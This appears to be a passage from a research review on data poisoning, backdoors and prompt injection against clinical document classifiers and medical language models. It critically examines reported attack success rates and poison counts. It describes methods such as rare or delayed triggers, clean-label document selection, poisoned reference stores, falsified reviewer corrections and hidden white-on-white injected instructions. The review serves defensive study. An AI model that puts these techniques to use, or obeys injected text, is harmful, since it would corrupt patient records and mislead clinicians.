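In a second experiment with ClinicalBERT, the researchers tested the attack in both directions. It succeeded 90.3% of the time both in making the model predict survival for patients who died and in making it predict death for patients who survived. The first result is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because 2,748 of the 3,107 visits in the test set ended in survival, so a model that predicts survival for everyone is 88.4% accurate. The model trained to turn deaths into survivals had a clean accuracy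 of 89.5%, which means about 326 errors if the figure comes from the whole test set. If nearly all of those errors were missed deaths, the model would already have predicted survival for 91% of the 359 patients who died, without any trigger, and the 90.3% success rate would be no evidence of a backdoor. The paper gives no recall figure that could show whether this happened.

The result in the other direction is much more convincing. That model made about 339 errors in total. It therefore predicted death for at most 12% of the survivors without the trigger, so the trigger must account for most of its 90.3%.

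The AUC figures from this experiment are harder to interpret. On unaltered data, AUC was 0.75 for one poisoning direction and 0.91 for the other, compared with 0.79 for ClinicalBERT in the main results. The researchers attribute the gap to the direction of poisoning. Because the gap is so wide, it is hard to treat differences of one or two hundredths in the main results as precise.

### Altered health records and ordinary training

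Altering the training data alone can be enough to plant a trigger when the records are numbers. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, also predicted deaths in intensive care from MIMIC-III, but used vital signs, laboratory values and other measurements instead of notes. Their data covered 21,139 patients, with 17 measurements in each of 48 hourly slots. They changed the values and labels of 1% to 5% of the training records, then trained logistic regression, simple neural network and LSTM models in the usual way.

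The trigger was a pattern of small changes to the measurements. To keep it plausible, the researchers made the changes follow each measurement's normal variation over time, so height stays nearly constant while blood pressure moves. They measured the size of a change t to one measurement as √(tᵀC⁻¹t), where C is the covariance matrix of that measurement's hourly values. They capped this size at 2, below the average of 6.89 for random noise over 48 values. They left missing values empty because about 57% of the entries were missing and filling them in would have looked suspicious.

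With under 5% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded on average 97% of the time for patients from outside the target class, and performance on clean data barely changed. The researchers had no knowledge of the models and did not touch the training process, so a hospital that trained on the altered records would build the backdoor into its own model. The LSTM resisted weaker triggers better than the two simpler models.

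*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* uses the pattern of missing values as the trigger. It reports a success rate of 98.5% with 1% of the training set poisoned. These results show that an attacker who can alter a structured dataset needs no help from whoever trains the model. They do not transfer directly to document classifiers, because a small change to a blood pressure reading has no close equivalent in a sentence.

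### An ordinary clinical word as the trigger

The experiment with "fever" comes closer to clinical documents, because Afane and colleagues used a public dataset of symptom descriptions with 22 possible diagnoses. They imagined a drug company that wants more diagnoses of hypertension, and poisoned the data so that the word "fever" would push the model towards that diagnosis. A person reading the training data would find nothing strange about the word, but might notice a description of another illness labelled as hypertension.

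Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of triggered texts for DistilBERT, 95.8% for MobileBERT and 68.8% for a small version of RoBERTa. The paper's discussion reports that success rises to 82% as the poison rate increases. It does not explain why this is lower than the two averages above 94%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

More seriously, the paper gives no accuracy for unpoisoned models. Real patients often report fever, and most of them do not have hypertension as their main problem. If the backdoor works whenever "fever" appears, the model must misclassify these patients too, which lowers clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was 78.8% for DistilBERT, 80.6% for MobileBERT and 88.4% for the small RoBERTa, which had the weakest backdoor. That pattern fits a trade-off between the attacker's use of the word and its normal meaning, but three models are too few to establish it. Afane and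 colleagues' defence raised DistilBERT's accuracy by about 15 points to 93.9%, which might reflect what the attack had taken away, but it slightly lowered the accuracy of the other two models.

*BadNL* (2020) describes the same trade-off for general text. Frequent words are hard to detect as triggers, but they make the attack less effective because they also occur in clean samples, which the model then misclassifies.

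The attack with an invented app name avoids this problem because genuine texts do not mention a nonexistent app. It aimed to have people with a social media addiction classified as psychologically healthy, and it succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases. However, "psychologically healthy" is not among the six dataset categories listed in the paper. If only poisoned texts carried that label, the model had no competing examples to learn from, and anyone who counted the labels would have found a new category. A third attack, in which vision-related words trigger a recommendation for a particular provider, targeted chatbots that write answers, so its results are not classifications.

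### Attacks that leave every label correct

A reviewer can spot an urgent note labelled "routine". Clean-label attacks avoid this mismatch by adding the trigger only to documents that already belong to the target class. They are harder to carry out because the model can already predict the label of a routine note from its text, so the loss is small and training tends to give the trigger little weight.

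Kirci and Gursoy tried to overcome this by choosing which documents to poison. They trained a substitute model on the same data and looked for target-class documents that it misclassified or classified with low confidence. The text of such documents is weak evidence for the label, so the classifier can learn to rely on the trigger instead. They tested this on film reviews and hate speech, with 2% of the training documents poisoned, across 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. The attack success rate averaged 42.2% with randomly chosen documents and 67.7% with the documents to which the substitute model gave the lowest probability of belonging to the target class.

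Part of that gain seems to come from failed training runs. In six of the 48 random-choice runs, the success rate was exactly zero and clean accuracy was either 49.9% on a two-class task or exactly 86.0% on the hate-speech data. The models in these runs probably assigned every document to one class and so learned neither the task nor the backdoor. Leaving out those six combinations raises the random-choice average to about 48% and leaves the careful-selection average at 68%, so careful selection still adds roughly 20 points instead of 25.

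When the poisoned documents were carefully chosen, the average success rate was 85% for rare words, 80% for an added sentence, 55% for syntax and 50% for Biblical style. The style trigger worked 85% to 99% of the time on film reviews averaging 234 words, but only 11% to 51% of the time on texts averaging under 20 words. Length may explain the gap, since a longer text has more room for a style to show, and this could matter for hospitals because discharge summaries are long. But the film reviews also came from a training set about three times as large, so the same poison rate meant 450 poisoned documents instead of about 150. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gap came from text length or the number of poisoned documents.

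The method assumes that the attacker can read the whole training set. A doctor with access to the archive might be able to do so, but a patient filling in a form could not, and their success rate would be closer to that of random choice. The study did not include tests on clinical text.

### Models that arrive already poisoned

A hospital that downloads a finished classifier takes on the risk that BadCLM demonstrates. Hospitals may more often download a general language model and fine-tune it on their own notes, in which case a backdoor has to survive the fine-tuning. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports that backdoors in general-text models can, carrying over from one pretrained model to several later classification tasks. About two insertions of the trigger were enough on average to cause a misclassification. Fine-tuning tended to erase triggers that were common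 words, presumably because those words appear in their normal use in clean training data. BadCLM does not show whether backdoors in clinical models also survive fine-tuning, because Lyu and colleagues planted theirs during the final fine-tuning.

The clinical experiments on poisoned language models mostly measured generated text. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) attacked BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical literature. They used both the published version and one they had fine-tuned on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. One attack fine-tuned the model on questions with poisoned answers, and the other edited its weights directly. Both aimed to make the model name the wrong treatment, for example mesna instead of Tylenol for pain.

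The fine-tuned models inserted the attacker's words much more often than clean models did and otherwise wrote about equally well, while direct editing produced less coherent answers. None of these outputs was a classification. Das and colleagues also use "trigger word" to mean the word they wanted in the answer, whereas a trigger in a backdoored classifier is a feature of the input that activates hidden behaviour.

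Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, come closer to classification. They fine-tuned GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models on answers based on 1,000 MIMIC-III discharge notes and tested them on about 200 more. One question was whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which is in effect a choice between two classes, although the model also wrote a justification. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean answers and for 2.5% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. The researchers also measured recommendations for certain tests, and those for MRI scans rose from 22% of patients to 85%.

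A clean fine-tuned model is a better baseline for this attack than the original model. After clean fine-tuning, the largest Llama 2 model recommended the vaccine for 87% of patients, while the poisoned version recommended it for 2.5%. Before any fine-tuning, the model recommended it for only 8%, so comparing the poisoned version with the original would make the attack look almost harmless.

These poisoned models had no secret trigger. They gave bad advice to nearly every patient when asked the relevant question, so a tester who asked about vaccines would have noticed immediately. A tester who relied on general medical exams would have missed the attack, because GPT-4 scored about the same on three standard sets of medical questions after clean and poisoned fine-tuning. The attack also needed many poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect kept growing until about 75% of the fine-tuning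 examples were poisoned. Someone in charge of the training could poison that many, but a coder adding a few false records could not.

### Getting the trigger into a document

After planting a backdoor, an attacker must still get the trigger into a later document. In intensive care, doctors and nurses write the notes, so an outsider who had tampered with a downloaded model would need one of them, or software that writes into the record, to add the trigger. Patients have more influence where their own words enter the document, as on the injury forms that Canadian emergency departments collect. Triggers could also enter through referral letters, copied laboratory comments or standard templates. Templates are particularly useful to an attacker because one change can reach thousands of documents.

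An insider who can edit both the note and its code hardly needs a backdoor, since they could enter the wrong code directly. A backdoor is attractive when nobody reviews the classifier's output, or when the insider wants the error to look like the software's fault. The trigger can be harder to apply to structured data. Triggering the attack by Joe and colleagues would require altering a patient's measurements across two days of records, either in the database or in the devices that feed it.

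The trigger must also survive any processing of the document before classification. Afane and colleagues cut every input to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a trigger in the last paragraph of a long letter would never have reached their models. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the MIMIC-III notes from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696. A summary would probably drop a meaningless string such as "tq" but keep a word such as "fever".

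Attackers can avoid these obstacles by choosing a feature that later documents will contain anyway, which is the exception Fendley and colleagues allow for. However, they then cannot control when the backdoor activates. This does not matter if they want to misclassify every note that mentions a certain drug, in which case the attack is much the same as targeted label flipping. But if they want to misclassify only a few chosen documents, any other document with the feature can also be misclassified, and those unintended errors may expose the attack.

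*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports how often 5,000 harmless requests accidentally activated backdoors in language models that carry out tasks for users. Between 0.8% and 1.2% of the requests activated backdoors with one-word triggers, and 0.2% or 0.3% activated those with two-word triggers. These rates are only a rough guide for hospitals, because the models were not classifiers and the requests were not clinical. At the same rates, a hospital that classifies 1,000 documents a day would see about ten accidental activations a day with a one-word trigger and two or three with a two-word trigger.

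An attacker who can alter the model package can also limit accidental triggering by delaying the backdoor. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a module that counts appearances of the trigger and does nothing until the count reaches a set number. They argue that this makes common words usable as triggers, though their experiments used rare ones.

When an honest note triggers the backdoor by accident, the effect depends on how reviewers label it. Suppose the attacker planted 100 poisoned notes, and 100 honest urgent notes happen to contain the trigger. If reviewers correct the labels and the notes return to the training set, m/(m + p) rises from 0 to 0.5 at the next retraining, and the backdoor is close to failing. If reviewers accept the model's wrong answers, those 100 notes enter the training set as "routine" and strengthen the backdoor.

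## How many poisoned documents an attack needs

The expression m/(m + p) is also relevant to whether a backdoor needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. This determines whether a larger training set protects a hospital. Suppose 100 poisoned notes are enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier trained on 10,000 notes. If success depends on the poison rate, an attacker would need 10,000 poisoned notes in an archive of a million. If it depends on the poison count, 100 would still be enough, and they would be harder to find in the larger archive.

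Without a trigger, the number of labels an attacker must flip grows in proportion to the number of notes in the targeted class. Relabelling half of the urgent notes takes 250 flips if there are 500 of them and 25,000 if there are 50,000. For a backdoor, the number depends on the trigger, because the poisoned notes must outnumber the m honest urgent notes that contain it. In the earlier example, 120 of 500 urgent notes mentioned fever. An archive 100 times as large would have about 12,000 such notes, so the attacker would need more than 12,000 poisoned ones. If the trigger is a nonsense word that appears in no honest note, m stays at zero as the archive grows. The attacker then needs only enough poisoned notes for the model to learn the association, and only experiments can show how many that is.

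### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

The largest such experiment concerns pretraining, a language model's initial training on general text before any fine-tuning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

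Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

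The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a drop by a factor of about 22. If the number of documents needed had grown in proportion to the training data, the largest model would have required more than 2,100, because 100 were too few even for the smallest. The number could still have grown more slowly, roughly doubling over the whole range, since the experiment only shows that the threshold was between 100 and 250 at each size.

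Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which might offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. A hospital that adds notes to its archive usually keeps the same model. The runs with half and double the data are closer to that situation because they varied the amount of text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the attack was about equally effective in those runs too.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

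Hospitals fine-tune classifiers far more often than they pretrain language models, so the fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

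This is a weaker test of dilution than it appears. The researchers included exactly one harmful request with a refusal for every poisoned example, and the data they added were harmless requests, which do not teach the model to refuse. But as a hospital archive grows, the number of correctly labelled urgent notes grows too.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer English questions in German when the trigger was present. Every clean example was an English question with an English answer, so all the added data taught the normal behaviour. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, had a larger effect than the size of the training set. With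 1,000 training examples, reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

Souly and colleagues also had a program search for a simple formula that fitted these results. If n is the size of the training set and p the poison count, the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^p).

Solving for p shows that the required count grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds ln(ln 50,000 / ln 500) / ln(1/0.9), or about five poisoned examples, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The formula's constants are less reliable than the slow growth it describes. For the smallest training set, it predicts 80% success with 32 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 required in the experiment. Rounding the constant to 0.9 could explain the gap, and the researchers warn that small changes in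 the data can produce a different equation.

### Why the count might matter, and how backdoors fade

Training programs process documents in batches and adjust the model once per batch. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. In experiments with Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned texts per batch. The attack needed more poisoned texts in total when more of them were in the same batch. They suggest, as a hypothesis for further work, that an attack requires a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so 50 poisoned texts in one batch would have less effect than 50 in separate batches.

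If it is correct, a larger training set could even help the attacker slightly. If 10,000 notes are shuffled into batches of 32, 250 poisoned notes fall into about 174 different batches. With 100,000 notes, they fall into about 241.

Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoors, but by very different amounts. In the Pythia models, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples cut the success rate almost to zero. Training that targeted the unwanted behaviour worked faster, and 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate of the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models below 30%.

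If a hospital keeps its existing classifier and trains it further on new, correctly labelled notes, a backdoor may weaken. If it retrains from scratch on the whole archive, the poisoned notes remain mixed in with the rest, and such mixing made the attack most effective in the Llama experiments.

None of these models classified documents; they produced gibberish, German text or answers to harmful requests. Souly and colleagues leave open whether other behaviours need more poisoned data. The closest work to classification they review is a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues on T5, a model that turns one text into another. As few as 100 poisoned examples made T5 treat chosen phrases as negative, but the experiment did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned data.

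### Poison-rate curves for text classifiers

Kirci and Gursoy tested their clean-label attack on classifiers at seven poison rates from 0.5% to 10%, using carefully selected documents and Biblical style as the trigger. On IMDB film reviews, the attack nearly always succeeded at poison rates of 1% to 2%. On the hate-speech data, success rose from zero at 0.5% to about 60% at 10%. On short film sentences, raising the rate above 5% brought little gain. Accuracy on clean documents stayed near 90% throughout.

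These curves cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the count of poisoned documents, because each training set had a fixed size and doubling the rate also doubled the count. Comparing the datasets does not settle this either, since their text lengths also differ, but it does show that neither number alone predicts success. For IMDB, 1% to 2% of the 22,500 training reviews is 225 to 450 documents, and for the hate-speech data, 10% of the 7,703 training comments is 770. The attack on the comments was much less successful despite its higher rate and count.

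### Experiments that separate count from rate

Separating the two requires varying the number of clean examples independently of the number of poisoned ones. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs that did this, using a backdoor that made Qwen3-4B, a small language model, misuse software tools. The runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time.

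Whether an attack succeeded depended on the number of poisoned examples, and success showed no steady trend with the poison rate. However, the number needed was far above 250. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The clean examples still helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden. The experiment varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples over a much narrower range than the work by Souly and colleagues.

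*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports the opposite test on models that match images with captions, keeping the poison rate constant while the dataset grew. The attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned captions and then levelled off, so the rate alone did not determine success. A dataset with noisier captions needed more poison, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of forming false associations in noisy data. Coding errors in clinical notes make one-sided label flipping easier, but they might make a backdoor harder to plant if clinical notes behave the same way, which nobody has shown.

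*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports results less favourable to attackers. The researchers planted backdoors during pretraining in models that carry out tasks, then tested them after three further stages of training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts. With 0.01% or 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. Even the lowest rate can amount to a lot of poison. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the size used for the paper's 4-billion-parameter model in a related set of runs, 0.0005% is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. The results suggest that some behaviours need more poison or do not survive later training, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

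These experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a document classifier grows with the size of its training set. Dai and Chen planted their backdoor with 100 film reviews, but only in a training set of 10,000. A direct test would be to train the same classifier on 10,000, 100,000 and a million notes, with 250 poisoned notes in each set, and compare the attack success rates.

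### Medical misinformation without a trigger

The best-known medical result on small amounts of poison concerns generated text. Alber, Yang and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine*. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, says they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The dataset was The Pile, a large collection of general and scientific text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 false articles written by a language model, and harmful content increased by 4.8%.

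The "4.8 percent increase" was in how often the model's completions were harmful. It is unclear whether that rate rose by 4.8 percentage points or by 4.8% of its starting value, which would be a much smaller effect. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the prompts were adversarial and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so ordinary testing would have missed the damage. TechSpot gives a different figure for the same level of poisoning, reporting incorrect information in over 7% of answers.

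Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100, according to TechSpot. That is 20 times as many articles as for their smaller model, for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the poison rate has to stay the same. If Souly and colleagues' finding applied here, 2,000 articles would still be enough.

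Both findings may be right, because the attacks differ. The false vaccine articles had no rare trigger, so they had to outweigh all the accurate text about vaccines in the corpus. In backdoor terms, m is large and grows with the dataset, as with the word "fever", so the attacker has to add more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. When a trigger string appears nowhere else, no clean text counteracts the gibberish that follows it. Neither team tested this explanation, but it gives a hospital a reason to expect that a larger archive will dilute misleading content and mislabelled notes better than it dilutes a rare trigger.

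*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites Alber and colleagues' study as evidence that the clinical stakes of poisoning "are not theoretical". That is fair for models that write medical text, but the study did not measure whether a model assigned the wrong code or urgency to a document.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples suffice in health care

Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, goes much further and claims that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI regardless of training set size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The evidence comes from 41 published studies rather than new experiments. A table gives poison counts for six kinds of model, with a clinical use for each.

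Several entries in the table do not match the works they cite. The entry on language models for clinical documentation and diagnosis lists 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, 250 to 500 poisoned samples and success rates of 60% to 80%. It cites Wan and colleagues, whose experiment on T5 needed as few as 100 poisoned samples. The model sizes and sample counts are those of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, but Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, not a success rate, and trained on billions of tokens, not the 1 million to 100 million listed.

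The entry on vision transformers, an image-recognition design introduced in 2020, cites a 2018 paper. The entry on image models for radiology and pathology lists mostly general image benchmarks as its test conditions. The clinical uses in the table therefore describe where hospitals might use such models, not what the experiments tested.

Abtahi's confidence ratings are more cautious than the headline claim. The paper reserves "high" confidence for attack scenarios directly supported by experiments relevant to health care, and rates all eight of its scenarios medium or low. It also uses repetition to explain why the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant, since a model that goes through the data three to five times processes 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times. Repetition may well help an attacker, but it cannot explain the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues,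 whose models went through the data only once.

The range of 100 to 500 is too narrow to cover even the laboratory results. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages from fewer than 100 poisoned examples, the tool-misuse backdoor needed at least 750, and 770 poisoned comments gave only about 60% success against the hate-speech classifiers. A hospital therefore cannot assume that 100 poisoned notes are harmless or that 500 would compromise its classifier. Abtahi has better support for the claim that adding clean data does little to stop a backdoor with a rare trigger, but that evidence comes from models that generate text or match images with captions.

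## Manipulating documents, feedback and reference stores after deployment

An attacker can influence a deployed classifier without having altered its original training set. A hospital, for example, may retrain the classifier on reviewers' corrections, let it look up entries in a reference store, or run it on documents that outsiders wrote. False corrections change the model's weights at the next retraining. Altered reference entries, and hidden instructions or edited words in incoming documents, take effect immediately without changing the weights, so inspecting the model file cannot reveal them.

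### False corrections that enter the next retraining

Suppose a hospital's classifier sorts 2,000 notes in a month, 200 of them urgent, and reviewers confirm or correct every category. Someone with a reviewer's account changes 60 urgent notes to routine. This falsifies 3% of the month's labels but affects 30% of the urgent notes. If the hospital retrains on that month alone, the false labels raise the effective threshold for "urgent" from 0.5 to about 0.71.

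The effect is much smaller if the hospital retrains on the past twelve months, which at the same volume contain 2,400 urgent notes. One month of false corrections then affects 2.5% of the urgent labels. An attacker who makes 60 changes every month raises that share by 2.5 points a month, to 30% after a year. When the attacker stops, the share falls by 2.5 points a month as the false labels drop out of the twelve-month window. If the hospital instead keeps every note in its archive, the false labels stay. With one clean year before the attack and one after it, 720 of 7,200 urgent notes, or 10%, would still have the wrong label.

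In the COVID-19 experiment by Yang, Triendl and colleagues, the harm became serious at a flip rate between 20% and 30%. If a text classifier had the same tolerance, the attacker in the twelve-month example would have to continue into the ninth month before doing serious damage.

The way a hospital chooses notes for review can make the attack easier. In the loop Mukhi and colleagues describe, people review only the cases where the model has low confidence. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 notes go to reviewers, 100 of them urgent, and only reviewed notes enter the next training set. The same 60 changes now affect 60% of the urgent labels, enough for the ideal classifier to stop marking any note as urgent. Honest reviewers are also most likely to disagree on low-confidence notes, so a false correction would not stand out.

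After retraining, the model marks urgent notes as routine more often. When a busy reviewer accepts one of these errors, it becomes another false label without further work by the attacker. The attack is harder where someone has to approve each new training set before the hospital uses it.

### Altered entries in a reference store

A language model with a reference store receives the task, the new document and a few similar entries from the store, and bases its answer on all of them. A changed entry does not change the model's weights and causes errors only until somebody removes or corrects it, but the wrong categories the model assigned in the meantime stay in the patients' records. If the hospital later trains the model on those records, the error becomes part of the weights.

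The poison rate of the whole store is a poor measure of the risk, because the model is given only the entries most similar to the document. Suppose a store holds 10,000 labelled summaries, 20 of which concern a particular drug, and an attacker adds 40 more about that drug with the wrong code. Poisoned entries make up 0.4% of the store but two thirds of the entries on the drug. If five of those entries are retrieved, more than three will be poisoned on average. A hospital could instead give the model the same ten labelled examples with every document. One altered label would then affect every classification, but anyone who reread the ten examples could find it.

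The closest medical experiment attacked generated answers about images and text, not a document classifier. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, poisoned stores that pair medical images with text. For each new image, the system finds the most similar stored image and gives its paired text to a language model. They could not see the queries in advance, but assumed that an attacker could obtain a sample of the store. They sorted the sample into 40 groups of similar images and chose an image near the centre of each group. They altered its pixels slightly so that the search software would place it even closer to the centre and return it for many different queries. The 40 altered images made up less than 1% of each store. One altered image appeared in the top five results for 5% of queries, up from 0.01% before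 the alteration.

The researchers also rewrote the text paired with each image. Language models tend to correct or reject obvious medical falsehoods, so the changes had to be plausible. They replaced "acute" with "chronic", viral pneumonia with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), or an immediate scan with a follow-up in six months. Such changes would also matter for a classifier that assigns urgency or diagnosis codes.

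The attack lowered the performance of five language models, including GPT-5, by an average of 8.78%, which appears to mean percentage points. It often did more damage when the model had to assign a label. In one such task, GPT-4o classified images of tissue samples, with scores scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. It scored 47 without a reference store, 93 with a clean one, and 78 or 71 with a poisoned one, depending on the search software. When the search returned a poisoned entry, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, although those queries may also have been harder than average.

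About half of GPT-4o's score came from the retrieved text, and this reliance made the attack work. A hospital that adds a reference store to improve coding accepts a similar risk. The size of that risk may differ, because the search in this experiment compared images, while a document classifier would compare texts. Simple filters may not help much. Yang, Zheng and colleagues tried three filters, which removed unusual entries or entries whose image and text did not match, and the search still returned the poisoned images about as often as before.

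### Instructions hidden in submitted documents

A language model used as a classifier usually receives its instructions and the document together as text, so it can mistake part of the document for an instruction. This is prompt injection, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines as input that a model interprets as instructions instead of data. The attacker changes only the document, not the model's weights, and the effect ends with that document, so this kind of injection is a form of evasion. An injection in a reference store is poisoning, and it keeps working until someone removes it. BERT-type classifiers receive no instructions to override, but added words can still mislead them.

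Staff may not see the inserted text if it is white on a white page or one point high, but the software that extracts text from the file still passes it to the model.

Attack success rates differ greatly between models and tasks. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted text into news articles that five systems sorted by topic. Between 15% and 54% of the attempts produced the attacker's intended category, depending on the system.

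Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested five language models on invented industrial documents such as shipping manifests and safety data sheets. The models followed inserted instructions in 59.0% of trials on customs classification and 64.0% on hazard classification. Across all six tasks, the rate was 57.0% when the instruction was inside the document and 73.2% when it was at the end of the prompt. The 57.0% rate is closer to the situation of a hospital receiving a letter from outside.

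Watson and colleagues searched the output for signs that the model had followed the inserted instructions, which included requests to omit details, change the format or leak information. These rates therefore do not measure how often a model chose the wrong category. The choice of model mattered more than the task. A Claude Sonnet model followed 10.7% of the instructions, GPT-4o 55.8%, and three small open models between 83.8% and 89.7%.

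Requests to replace a true fact with a false one worked best, and GPT-4o complied with all of them. Commands to ignore the original instructions worked least often. The researchers suggest that a request to change a fact resembles ordinary use, because people often tell a model that information is wrong. Such a request might look even more ordinary in a medical record, where amendments are routine.

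Some models seem to resist injection well. One of them, Jev, gives a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested it on 510 cases in which it had to choose an action. Inserted text made Jev choose the attacker's option 1.8% of the time, or 3.5% after the researchers used Jev's scores to refine the text. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that common injections changed none of Jev's correct decisions about emails.

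The news-sorting systems also chose from a fixed list of options, so such a list does not explain this resistance. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of 30 models that choose between given options, shows that protection can be uneven. GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M resisted ordinary text edits best of the 30, with an error rate of 11.4%, but injected text made it choose the attacker's option 55.3% of the time. *DecisionRobust* picked these attacks by testing candidates on six other models, so the rates describe selected attacks, not typical ones.

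Some job applicants already hide text in their resumes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real resumes and found hidden injected text in about 1%. More than 90% of the injections contained no instruction and were mostly extra content, such as lists of skills, that applicants hoped the software would count in their favour. At most about 200 resumes therefore contained instructions. The study measured how often applicants tried this, not whether it worked. hireEZ, the recruitment company that supplied the resumes, has built the study's detectors into its products.

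*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) used synthetic resumes to measure whether injections changed the outcome of resume screening. For classifiers, this is a more useful measure than signs of obedience in the output. With several filters in place, 16.7% of attacks still worked. None worked when the system put the resume in a marked section and told the model to treat everything there as data. Barach designed both the defence and the test, so others need to confirm that result.

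Medical tests of prompt injection have mostly examined models that give advice. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that injections succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with patients, including cases in which the model recommended drugs unsafe in pregnancy. This rate is weak evidence of how often injections would succeed against classifiers, because a model that writes advice can go wrong in far more ways than one that picks a category.

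### False statements in clinical prose

A false statement in a document can also mislead a model, even when the document gives the model no instructions. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a study of this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They used real discharge summaries from the MIMIC databases, and two physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each. One example, given in Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?*, advises patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

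The press release reports nine models and more than a million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a more detailed account, reports 20 models and over 3.4 million prompts. The rates below come from accounts of the 20-model version.

Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted the fabricated recommendation 46.1% of the time when it appeared in a discharge summary. They accepted 8.9% of health myths from Reddit. Across all material, including short physician-written clinical scenarios, the rate was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of false claims overall, while some smaller models accepted more than 60%. One medical model accepted 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

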